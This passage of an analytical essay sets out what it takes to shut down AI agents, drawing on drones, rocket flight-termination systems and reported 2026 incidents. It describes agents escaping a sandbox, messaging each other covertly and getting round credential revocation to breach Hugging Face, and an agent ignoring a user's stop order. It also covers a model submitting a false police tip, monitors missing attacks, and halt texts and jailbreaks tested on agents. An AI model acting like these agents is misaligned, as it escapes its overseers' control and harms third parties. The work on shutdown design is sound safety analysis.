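The next drone, on 5 March 1971, also flew exactly as planned. McLucas described the failed recovery of its hatch in the National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Mission Over South China* (1971). The parachute used for the midair catch came away, so the JC-130 couldn't catch the hatch. The main parachute lowered the hatch to the sea, where it sank after a Navy crew made mistakes in picking it up. McLucas suspected that a faulty valve had let the parachute compartment overheat for more than an hour.

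The last mission, on 20 March 1971, used drone 527, the spare that the B-52 had carried on the December mission. The drone was lost over Yunnan, in south-west China, on the final part of the route. Local authorities found the wreckage, which lay for years in the junkyard of the China Aviation Museum before the museum moved it to the exhibition area in 2010. Either the drone's charge didn't fire, or the explosion left enough of the aircraft to put on display.

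The targets are less certain than the dates. The National Interest's *The Mach 3 D-21 Drone Was a Secret America Cold War Spy* (2019) describes the flights as attempts to spy on China's nuclear programme, and other secondary accounts name the Lop Nor test site in the north-west. But the NRO's memos repeatedly place the missions over South China, and the December analysis refers to "priority targets" there.

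In April 1971, McLucas wrote in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Future of Drones and Aircraft in Overhead Reconnaissance* that the flights over China had produced "essentially no successful drone coverage". He estimated that it would take about a year to show that the drone was reliable, and he preferred to spend the money on satellites.

Still, on two of the three later missions the drone flew its full route and ejected its hatch as planned, so the navigation repair seems to have worked. The film was lost because of parachute problems and a botched pickup.

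### Did anyone ever use command destruct?

No released record clearly shows a crew destroying a D-21B by radio. The best candidate is still the April 1968 drone, whose destruction the NRO left unexplained.

The other early failures don't settle the matter. The drone launched in December 1967 lost hydraulic power about 1,400 miles out, far beyond the bomber's radio range. The January 1968 drone may have been barely within range when it pitched down and rolled, probably because of an electrical fault, but the NRO's launch summary contains no mention of a command. There is no information on how the November 1967 flight ended.

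The former Honeywell staff who worked on the drone rate the destruct signal at least as highly as Chapman did, but neither their account nor his mentions anyone sending it.

This silence is fairly weak evidence. When the programme ended, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Project TAGBOARD* (1971) instructed the State Department's document controllers to destroy papers that dealt only with Tagboard or send them to a central repository. Other offices presumably got the same instruction. A crew's log of the commands it sent is the kind of paper that might have disappeared.

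## What shutdown authority consists of

In November 1969 the bomber crew had a destruct switch, a working radio and permission to use both, and the drone still ended up in Soviet hands. Shutdown authority therefore has to mean more than having a switch. It is the recognised right to end a system's operation, together with working means of doing so, and it depends on seven conditions:

- a recognised holder, whom everyone involved accepts as entitled to give the order
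- knowledge that something is wrong, early enough to act on it
- a working channel to carry the order to the system
- a receiving mechanism that the system cannot refuse, whatever its other parts are doing
- an effect that ends the system's operation
- coverage of everything that must stop, for as long as it could do harm
- a safe default on silence, for when no command or renewal reaches the system

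The default for when no order arrives is a fallback. It applies whether nobody sent an order or the order couldn't get through, but it doesn't help when an order arrives and has no effect.

Someone who holds shutdown authority can also decide not to use it. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket pitched over just after liftoff and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket carried a destruct system. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan, a journalist writing in *Aerospace America*, that China chose not to fire it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. If that is right, the controllers had working equipment to stop the rocket but judged it too risky to use.

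### Pausing, recall and other ways to stop

Several weaker measures look like shutdown, and the building-supplies firm's invoice agent shows how they differ.

A pause keeps everything the agent needs to carry on. If the accountant freezes the harness, the transcript survives, and anyone who can unfreeze the harness can restart the agent from the same step. Pausing is often the better choice for software because a mistaken pause does little harm, but somebody has to make sure the agent stays paused. Rocket ranges don't accept a pause in place of termination. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a shared rulebook for US test ranges, requires termination to be irrevocable once it starts.

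Recall means telling a system to come back or wrap up its work. The accountant could message the agent to stop emailing suppliers and write up what it has found so far. Recall depends on the agent following instructions, so it's least reliable when an agent has started ignoring them. The D-21B crew had no way to recall the drone.

Removing access means cancelling the agent's credentials. Without the mailbox credential, the agent can't email anyone, but its five processes keep reading invoices. If the model's developer also rejects the harness's requests, no process can take another step that needs the model, and removing access is then very close to shutdown.

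Containment limits in advance the damage a faulty system can do. The accountant did this by choosing a bank credential that couldn't move money, and test ranges do it by clearing people out of the area where debris could fall. Containment works even if nobody notices the fault, but it doesn't stop the faulty system from running.

Clean-up deals with what the system has already done, such as the email it sent to the supplier. Shutdown has to stop the job that checks the mailbox every morning, because it will run again tomorrow. Shutdown can also cause damage that needs cleaning up. In July 2011 officials at Vandenberg, in California, destroyed an unarmed Minuteman missile that had headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Nobody was hurt, but Burton Catledge, then an Air Force commander, told O'Callaghan that officials couldn't confirm whether anybody was underneath.

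### How rocket ranges hold the power to destroy

In traditional range safety, an officer on the ground follows a rocket on tracking and telemetry displays and can order its destruction by radio. In August 1998, an exposed wire shorted a Titan IV rocket's guidance computer about 40 seconds into its flight, and the range destroyed the rocket at 45 seconds. This delay is consistent with the three to five seconds that a NASA official told O'Callaghan a human decision typically takes. Many newer rockets carry a computer that makes the decision on board.

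The range standard has requirements for all seven conditions, though it isn't organised around them. The holder of the authority is the range's own safety staff, who physically operate the destruct consoles. The company or military programme flying the rocket may not trigger destruction without their approval, so the decision doesn't rest with the people who most want the flight to continue. The knowledge requirement is that the range can track the vehicle and receive data on its state. The channel is usually a radio link at 421, 425 or 428 megahertz, close to the 430 the D-21B used.

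The receiving mechanism has to work independently of the rocket's other systems. It normally has its own power, and its terminate signal goes directly to the devices that arm the charges, so a malfunctioning guidance computer can't block the order. Termination has to disable every propulsion system that could reach a protected area, including stages that break away early and any motors in the payload. An aircraft that flies itself needs a dedicated termination link and has to stay inside the evacuated area if that link is lost.

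Coverage also has to last as long as the range is responsible for safety. A rocket launched near a town endangers people from the first seconds, when the range has it in full view. Coverage of the D-21B was worse, because its owners feared capture most, and that danger began only once the crew could no longer send an order.

The standard sets a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, which means the evidence has to rule out a failure rate worse than one in a thousand with that confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take at least 2,995 successes in a row. If a system worked only 99.9% of the time, the chance of *n* straight successes would be 0.999ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 5% until *n* reaches 2,995. No one destroys that many rockets in tests. Builders instead meet the requirement by following the standard's rules for design, component testing and pre-flight checks, so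 0.999 is a prediction from engineering practice and not a measured success rate.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applied this figure separately to the termination system on the rocket and to the command system that controls it. Two independent systems that just met it would both work about 998 times in 1,000. Neither figure accounts for the chance that a person fails to notice the fault or decides not to act.

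The Federal Aviation Administration's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance on commercial launches, bases the required reliability of a flight safety system on how many casualties to expect if a given failure happens. Above 0.01 expected casualties, the operator needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence is enough, which 29 successes in a row would demonstrate. At or below 0.001, the rules don't require a flight safety system.

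The circular's definition of reliability also includes not destroying a healthy vehicle. In May 2017 controllers lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into its flight, and a safety officer terminated it at an altitude of 224 kilometres. Rocket Lab later traced the lost telemetry to a programming error in ground equipment. In January 2018 controllers lost telemetry from an Ariane 5 that had flown in the wrong direction over a town in French Guiana. It kept flying and put both its satellites into orbit, though lower than planned. Lost telemetry is weak evidence about a rocket's condition, so an officer who has to act on it will sometimes destroy a working rocket and sometimes spare a dangerous one.

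### Starship, April 2023

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship spun out of control on its first full test flight from Texas. The onboard safety system issued a destruct command and, according to SpaceX, fired all its detonators as expected, but the rocket stayed in one piece and kept tumbling.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, said nine days later that the system had taken roughly 40 seconds to rupture the tanks (MyRGV, 2023). The exact delay is uncertain because SpaceX didn't answer when Spaceflight Now asked what time the command had gone out. The outlet's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* (2023) puts the break-up at 237.474 seconds after engine ignition, so a 40-second delay would mean the command went out at about 3 minutes 17 seconds. Charlie Garcia, a rocket engineer who studied the video frame by frame, saw venting just after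 three minutes that may have come from the charges. If it did, the delay was closer to a minute.

It isn't even clear that the charges destroyed the rocket. Musk thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped to break it up.

The system detected the fault, the command reached the charges and the charges went off, but a 120-metre rocket full of propellant continued to fall. A test that ended when the detonators fired would have recorded a success. So the effect condition needs a time limit. The operation has to end before the system can do the harm the holder is trying to prevent. The debris fell harmlessly into the Gulf of Mexico, but with the same delay just after liftoff, an intact rocket could have come down among spectators.

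In a letter that MyRGV quotes, an FAA official called the gap "an unexpected delay". The FAA (2023) closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX fitted larger charges for the second flight, that November. The safety system triggered again near the end of the upper stage's flight, and the larger charges seemed to work, according to OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023).

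### The Reaper that its own side shot down

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost "positive control" of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, over Afghanistan. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains the phrase as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper stayed on course to leave Afghan airspace. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft then "took proactive measures" to bring it down.

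Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, based on a *New York Times* report about leaked Pentagon documents. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that disabled the Reaper's engine. The controller regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside. The Air Force's statement mentions the mountain but not the restored link.

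The Air Force still had the authority to stop the Reaper, and its operators knew that something was wrong. But the control link had failed, and without it the aircraft kept flying towards Tajikistan by default. The missile solved both problems because it needed no radio link to the Reaper and could disable the engine whatever the aircraft was set to do. So an order to stop doesn't have to go through the system's own receiver. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is cutting the power to its server.

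Physical force worked against the Reaper because there was one aircraft, the Air Force knew where it was, and a fighter could reach it before the border. The D-21B flew too high and too fast for its own side to try the same thing. Even the missile fired at the Reaper may not have ended its flight, because an aircraft without an engine can still glide. The range standard addresses this problem by requiring that an aircraft be unable to glide when a range ends its flight by moving its control surfaces.

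### Multiplying the odds

Each of these cases turned on a single weak link. The chance that a whole stop works is the product of the chances at each link:

P(stop) = P(detect) × P(decide, given detection) × P(deliver, given a decision) × P(effect, given delivery)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four rates are 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.98. Each is high, but their product is 0.796, so about one fault in five would go unstopped. Out of 1,000 faults, people would miss 100 and notice another 45 without ordering a stop. About 43 orders would get lost, and about 16 would arrive but fail to work.

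Improving the weakest link helps most. Raising detection to 0.99 would bring the total to 0.88, while a perfect effect would bring it only to 0.81. Even if delivery and effect each reached the ranges' 0.999, the total would be only 0.85 with the human links unchanged, so builders can spend a lot of money on the explosive end of the chain and gain very little.

The rates also have to come from situations in which something has already gone wrong, because a fault that makes a stop necessary may also damage the means of stopping. On Starship, fires in the booster cut its connection to the main flight computer, so the rocket lost control of most of its engines. A delivery rate measured on a healthy system would probably be too high. The FAA's draft circular assigns zero reliability to any termination system that can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act.

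A system can also be set to stop itself by default when an order fails to arrive. If it did so every time, and the stop took effect at the same rate of 0.98, the total would rise to 0.84. This default would still miss the 100 faults nobody noticed, unless it also responded to a sign of the fault itself, as the drone's altitude switches did.

### The argument from the drone

The case for treating the D-21B as a model for agents has two premises and a conclusion:

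1. The bomber crew had shutdown authority over the drone, because the arrangement met all seven conditions.
2. AI agents resemble the drone in the respects that allowed it to meet them.
3. So the same design would give a launching platform shutdown authority over its agents.

The premise about the drone depends on every condition and is already too broad. The table compares the period when the crew had telemetry with the long period after the command receiver shut off.

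| Condition | With telemetry | After the receiver went off |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Launch control officer | Nobody able to act |
| Knowledge | Height, speed, heading, engine data | None until the recovery area |
| Channel | Radio from the bomber | None |
| Receiving mechanism | Command receiver, once the charge was armed | Altitude switches |
| Effect | Explosive charge | The same charge |
| Coverage | One airframe | One airframe, but not the ejected hatch |
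| Default on silence | Altitude destruct, if the drone had climbed high enough | Altitude destruct, if the drone descended |

The holder condition was clear on paper, since guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the decision to destroy the drone to the officer on the bomber. With ten minutes of telemetry, the officer would hardly have had time to ask anyone else. Permission to fly had to come from higher up. Under the *TAGBOARD Program Concept*, the 303 Committee, a senior group in Washington that reviewed covert operations, would approve missions month by month, and the Joint Chiefs would then direct each one.

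The altitude trigger's effect is more doubtful. According to the same guidance, it ruled out the drone "ever being recovered intact". That may be strictly true, but the wrecks in the Soviet Union and China show how much could survive. If useful wreckage remains, destroying the drone ends the flight without fully protecting the secret.

The premise about the drone therefore holds only for the roughly nine minutes when the crew had both telemetry and a live destruct command. For most of the remaining time, the drone had only a default, which did not catch the navigation fault of November 1969.

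The premise that an AI agent is like the drone depends most on knowledge, the receiving mechanism, effect and coverage. The officer could compare the drone's telemetry with minimum values set before the flight, so someone overseeing an agent would need a comparable standard of normal behaviour. The drone's destruct circuit didn't rely on the navigation computer to comply, so an agent's stop mechanism would have to work even if the model didn't comply. An explosion destroyed the drone permanently, but stopping a process that uses a model leaves the weights file intact. The drone was also a single object, whereas the invoice agent already consisted of five processes and a scheduled job.

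The shutdown channel may be easier to keep open for an agent than for the drone. The drone flew out of radio range, but an agent that uses a model in a remote data centre has to contact the model at every step, so the host has regular opportunities to cut the agent off. That advantage disappears if somebody runs the model's weights on their own machine.

The conclusion relies most heavily on the drone's default response to receiving no command, because that default applied for most of the flight. Anyone copying the design for agents would need a trigger that works without an officer watching. For an aircraft, loss of height was a simple and fairly good sign of trouble. An agent has no obvious equivalent, since one that is emailing suppliers about debts that don't exist can look as if it is working normally.

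## Seeing the fault and delivering the stop command

On the B-52, the officer who read the drone's telemetry could also order its destruction. An AI agent also needs a link that carries reports back and commands out, but the people who see a fault may work for a different company from those who can stop the agent. This happened in July 2026, when one company's agents broke into another company's systems.

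### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without direct internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It published a technical report on the breach that August.

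The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get answers. They left messages for each other on an internal server meant only to supply software packages, and they found ways to reach the internet through it. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

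OpenAI had several chances to step in. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the board was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package server offline. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access, so they took the server down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server.

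So on 27 June detection worked, but the staff made the wrong decision and let the run continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and the company accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. These agents were supposed to be attacking software, so the staff may have thought an agent probing the network was part of the test.

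The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and concerned a different attack by agents, on OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators connected the two attacks only on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

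Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. An agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the responders acted.

OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Under that rule, an alert that reached someone at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 12:33, before any of those steps. OpenAI has also expanded its use of automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work. It believes these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight,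 and the June alert had also come in good time.

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort real signals from the daily noise. It then revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could shut the agents out, but it had nobody to ask to stop them because it didn't know which model was driving them or who was running them. OpenAI, which could have stopped them, didn't know they were there.

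Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a model with published weights on its own machines instead.

### Incidents that took months to surface

At 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

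Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

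OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the response.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a smaller case with a similar delay. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it.

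The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). CBS News dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip, so the full delay was nearer to three months.

Two days after that notice, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

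A stop command would not have helped in Philadelphia, because submitting a form takes only a moment and afterwards there is nothing to interrupt. The Medicare agent had also presumably finished its work weeks before anyone looked. Actions like these need to be checked before an agent takes them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check, built by Anthropic. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than waiting for someone to read a display, but it covers only the behaviour on its list. The Philadelphia agent was on the web because its task required it, so this classifier would probably have let the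 tip through. Anthropic addressed that risk more bluntly by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### How much a monitor catches

Anthropic has also measured how often its automated monitoring detects sabotage and other misbehaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) cites the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and tested the monitoring on them ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed twenty every time.

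The monitoring caught the other twelve attacks on some tries and missed them on others. It must have caught each of these between one and nine times, so it made between 92 and 188 catches in 400 tries, or 23% to 47%. The earlier example assumed that people would detect 90% of faults. Replacing that figure with Anthropic's range, and leaving the other rates unchanged, lowers the chance of a successful stop from about 80% to between 20% and 42%.

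Anthropic deliberately made these attacks hard to spot, so ordinary faults may be easier to catch. But METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Some agents have also weakened their own monitoring.

### Where an operator can cut an agent off

Someone who has noticed a fault and decided to act can try to stop the agent at any of several layers. The speeds in this table are rough and apply when the right person is already at the controls.

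| Layer | Who can do it | How fast | What may keep running | Needs the agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation | The user | At the next step, if the harness delivers it | Everything | Yes |
| Ending the process | Whoever controls the machine | About a second | Sub-agents elsewhere, scheduled jobs | No |
| Refusing model calls | Whoever runs the model | At the next step | The harness, scripts already started | No |
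| Revoking credentials | The service or account owner | At once, or when the token expires | The process and its other access | No |
| Blocking the network | Whoever runs the network | Seconds to minutes | Work on the machine itself | No |
| Suspending the hosting account | The cloud company or account administrator | Minutes | Anything hosted elsewhere | No |
| Cutting power | Data-centre staff | At once | Anything on other machines | No |

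An instruction to the agent is the easiest stop command to send and the least dependable. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta was using an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, when the agent began deleting emails from her inbox. By her account, she told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, so she had to run to the computer it was running on and stop it there. Her message depended on the agent complying, whereas at the computer she could end the process without its cooperation.

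Ending an agent's process may not keep it stopped, because engineers often set up a supervising program that restarts anything that crashes. Unless somebody switches off the supervisor too, the agent may be back within seconds. It can also be hard to stop one agent without stopping others that share its software. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single agent instance. According to MuleSoft, the alternative is to shut down the whole runtime, the shared software the agents run on, which takes several minutes and stops the healthy agents too.

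Refusing model calls doesn't stop everything immediately. If one of the invoice agent's sub-agents had already written and started a script, the script would run to the end because it no longer needs the model. OpenAI used this layer on 25 July, six days after its alert, when it stopped all use and training of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Revoking a credential works only where a service checks it. Okta, which sells login systems, offers a manual switch that stops an agent from getting new tokens. A token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the service checks each time whether it has been cancelled.

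After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, the agents got around the revocation by picking up credentials that other people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. They also stole the key the package server used to sign its access tokens. Anyone with that key could make new tokens that the server would accept, so cancelling old ones achieved little. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI responded by blocking the research environment's access to the server.

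Blocking the network ran into a similar problem. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then went through the package server, which the controls allowed it to use. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarizes the failure: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." On 20 July OpenAI denied all outbound access from the research environment, then removed the package server from it.

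Suspending a hosting account stops everything hosted under it, including work unrelated to the fault, but doesn't affect anything hosted elsewhere. By mid-July the agents had run code in a container (a walled-off software environment) that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They had also stored data and stolen credentials in a stranger's account on another service. Even if OpenAI had suspended every cloud account it owned, the container and the stored data and credentials would have remained.

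Cutting a machine's power stops any software running on it, but somebody has to find the right machine, which other customers may be sharing. Cloud systems often restart a failed machine's work on another, so cutting the power without also cancelling the job may just move the agent. Cutting the power also erases the machine's working memory, which investigators may need.

In practice, responders use several layers at once. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents were using for messages. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, which it evidently had no quick way to do in July.

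### Stopping an agent with text it reads

Website operators who find a stranger's agent attacking their site can't end the agent's process or refuse its model calls. They can block the agent, as Hugging Face did, or put text on a page and hope the agent stops when it reads it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested the second option in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, using a benchmark called KILLBENCH.

The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses. They wrapped each prompt in one of ten jailbreaks, which are wordings that make a model less likely to refuse. They also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the stopping text would disrupt legitimate agents.

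The four agent set-ups were an ordinary text-only agent, one that could also see images, one instructed to ignore any halt order it found on a page, and one built on a model modified to remove its safety training. Running the first three on each of Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 gave twelve combinations, and the modified model made thirteen.

The researchers placed the text in the second page that each agent opened, so every agent that hadn't already refused its task was sure to receive it. They did this to separate delivery (whether the text reaches the agent) from compliance (whether the agent stops once it does). Their main measure also leaves out the agents that refused on their own:

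halt rate = share that stop on first reading the text ÷ share that reach the text

If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the other 60 stop as soon as they read the text, the halt rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%.

The researchers compared four kinds of text: a direct command to stop, written by hand; a legal warning that cited real computer-crime laws; a string of characters that an algorithm had tuned against a different model; and text produced by a method called AutoGuard. In AutoGuard, one AI model proposed wordings, the researchers tried them on agents, and an algorithm gradually favoured the ones that worked. The resulting text is meant to lead the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate, instead of just ordering it to stop.

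| Text on the page | Mean halt rate, harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest single halt rate was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. The averages combine widely different results from different models. Across all four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and only 8.9% for Gemma4. When agents had been told in advance to ignore such text, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%.

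After a model's safety training was removed, AutoGuard still halted it 39% of the time and the direct command 36%, but the legal warning worked only 0.16% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the modification had removed the model's tendency to obey laws but not its tendency to follow text that looked like a developer's instructions.

The effect on harmless tasks is the bigger problem. The direct command also stopped nearly every legitimate agent, so a site that used it would effectively close itself to agents. Even AutoGuard reduced legitimate agents' successes by almost three-quarters. A site could limit the damage by adding the text only to sensitive pages, such as account settings or bulk downloads.

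These figures come from one run of each test, and GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current agents. They are also upper limits, because real agents may never open the right page. If four agents in five saw AutoGuard's text, its average would drop from 47% to about 38%.

I expect newer agents to be harder to stop this way, even if they have no motive to resist. Criminals also hide instructions in web pages, to trick agents into leaking data or sending money, so developers try to make agents ignore instructions from pages they visit. An agent that learns to do this well will ignore a website's order to stop.

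On the D-21B, the command receiver was wired to the charge, so no computer had to interpret the destruct order. A stop command written on a page the agent reads goes into the same input as the rest of its task, and the model's next output depends on all of that input. Ending the agent's process is much closer to the drone's system, but only someone who controls the machine running the agent can do it.

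### When no reply comes back

An operator who sends a stop command and gets no reply can't tell from the silence alone what happened. The command may have been lost on the way, it may have arrived and failed, or it may have worked and only the confirmation was lost.

The rates from the earlier example show how much doubt this leaves. A command has a 0.95 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.98 chance of working. Suppose that the agent's machine sends a confirmation only after a real stop, and that the confirmation also has a 0.95 chance of getting through. Before hearing anything, the operator can be 93% confident that the command will work. If no confirmation comes, the chance that the agent has stopped is:

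(0.95 × 0.98 × 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.40

So silence turns a very likely success into a probable failure, although there's still a 40% chance that everything went to plan.

More messages can't remove all doubt on both sides. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose the generals had a plan that guaranteed a joint attack with the fewest possible messages. The plan would have to work even if the last messenger were captured, so the last message would be unnecessary, and the plan would not use the fewest possible. Therefore, no plan that depends on messages can guarantee a joint attack.

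A stop command doesn't need agreement on both sides. The agent's machine can stop whether or not its confirmation reaches the operator. The operator can also keep resending the command until a confirmation arrives, because stopping something twice does no harm. Resending works well when messages are occasionally lost, but it won't help if the same fault is blocking every message. The operator then needs to try another layer.

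An agent's own message that it has stopped is poor evidence, because an agent that can still write messages is still running. The operating system can confirm only that a process has ended, and the model's host can confirm only that requests have stopped.

OpenAI's July records include two partial confirmations that proved misleading. On 6 July, after engineers rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Anyone who saw those errors could reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked, but agents got through about 35 hours later. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running and handling very little traffic. The invoice agent's daily mailbox job would be just as easy to miss, because it does nothing for most of the day.

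## Copies, sub-agents and effects that outlast the agent

An order to stop the invoice agent could refer to several things. Parts of an agent can carry on after its process has ended, and some of them can restart it, whereas a destroyed D-21B couldn't resume its mission.

| What may need stopping | In the invoice example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The process that divided up the invoices | Ending the process |
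| Its saved state | The transcript and notes on disk | Deleting or locking the files |
| Its sub-agents | Four processes, one for each quarter | Ending each process |
| Other instances of the same model | Agents working for the developer's other customers | Refusing model calls |
| Copied weights | None, unless somebody has taken the file | Deleting every copy |
| Work already in motion | The daily mailbox job, any credentials issued | Cancelling each one |

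How much of this has to stop depends on where the fault is. If a misleading email got into one agent's transcript, ending that instance may be enough, provided it hasn't already passed the email's contents to its sub-agents and nobody restarts it from the same transcript. A bug in the harness affects every agent the firm runs on it. A fault from training is in the weights, so every instance of the model has it, including those used by other companies. Responders often don't know at first which kind of fault they have.

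An order can also be too broad. The developer could stop the invoice agent by switching the model off for everyone, but that would interrupt service for all its other customers because of one firm's emails.

Lawyers have begun to define agents broadly enough to cover copies and sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register of agents. Its definition of an agent includes anything that another agent creates, such as a copy of itself, and several agents acting together. A stop order based on that definition would cover the sub-agents, but somebody would still have to find them.

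### Ten sub-agents, three with working credentials

Suppose the building-supplies firm extends its search to the last ten years. The agent starts ten sub-agents on rented machines, one for each year. At 9 p.m. a supplier rings the accountant to complain about demands for money it doesn't owe. The accountant logs in and ends the original agent's process.

That stops only one of the eleven instances. Operating systems don't normally end a process when the process that started it ends, and these sub-agents are on other machines anyway. They keep working as orphans, with nowhere to send their results.

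Next the accountant cancels the mailbox credential. The seven sub-agents that were using it can't send any more email, but they keep reading invoices and adding to the bill. The other three have their own twelve-hour tokens, which the mail service issued at the original agent's request. If the service recorded those tokens as derived from the original credential, cancelling the original can cancel them too. If it issued them as separate credentials, they work until nine the next morning.

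If three sub-agents each send one email every four minutes, they send 45 an hour, or 540 before their tokens expire. If the accountant finds and cancels the tokens at midnight, 135 emails will already have gone out. Tokens that lasted only an hour would have limited the total to 45.

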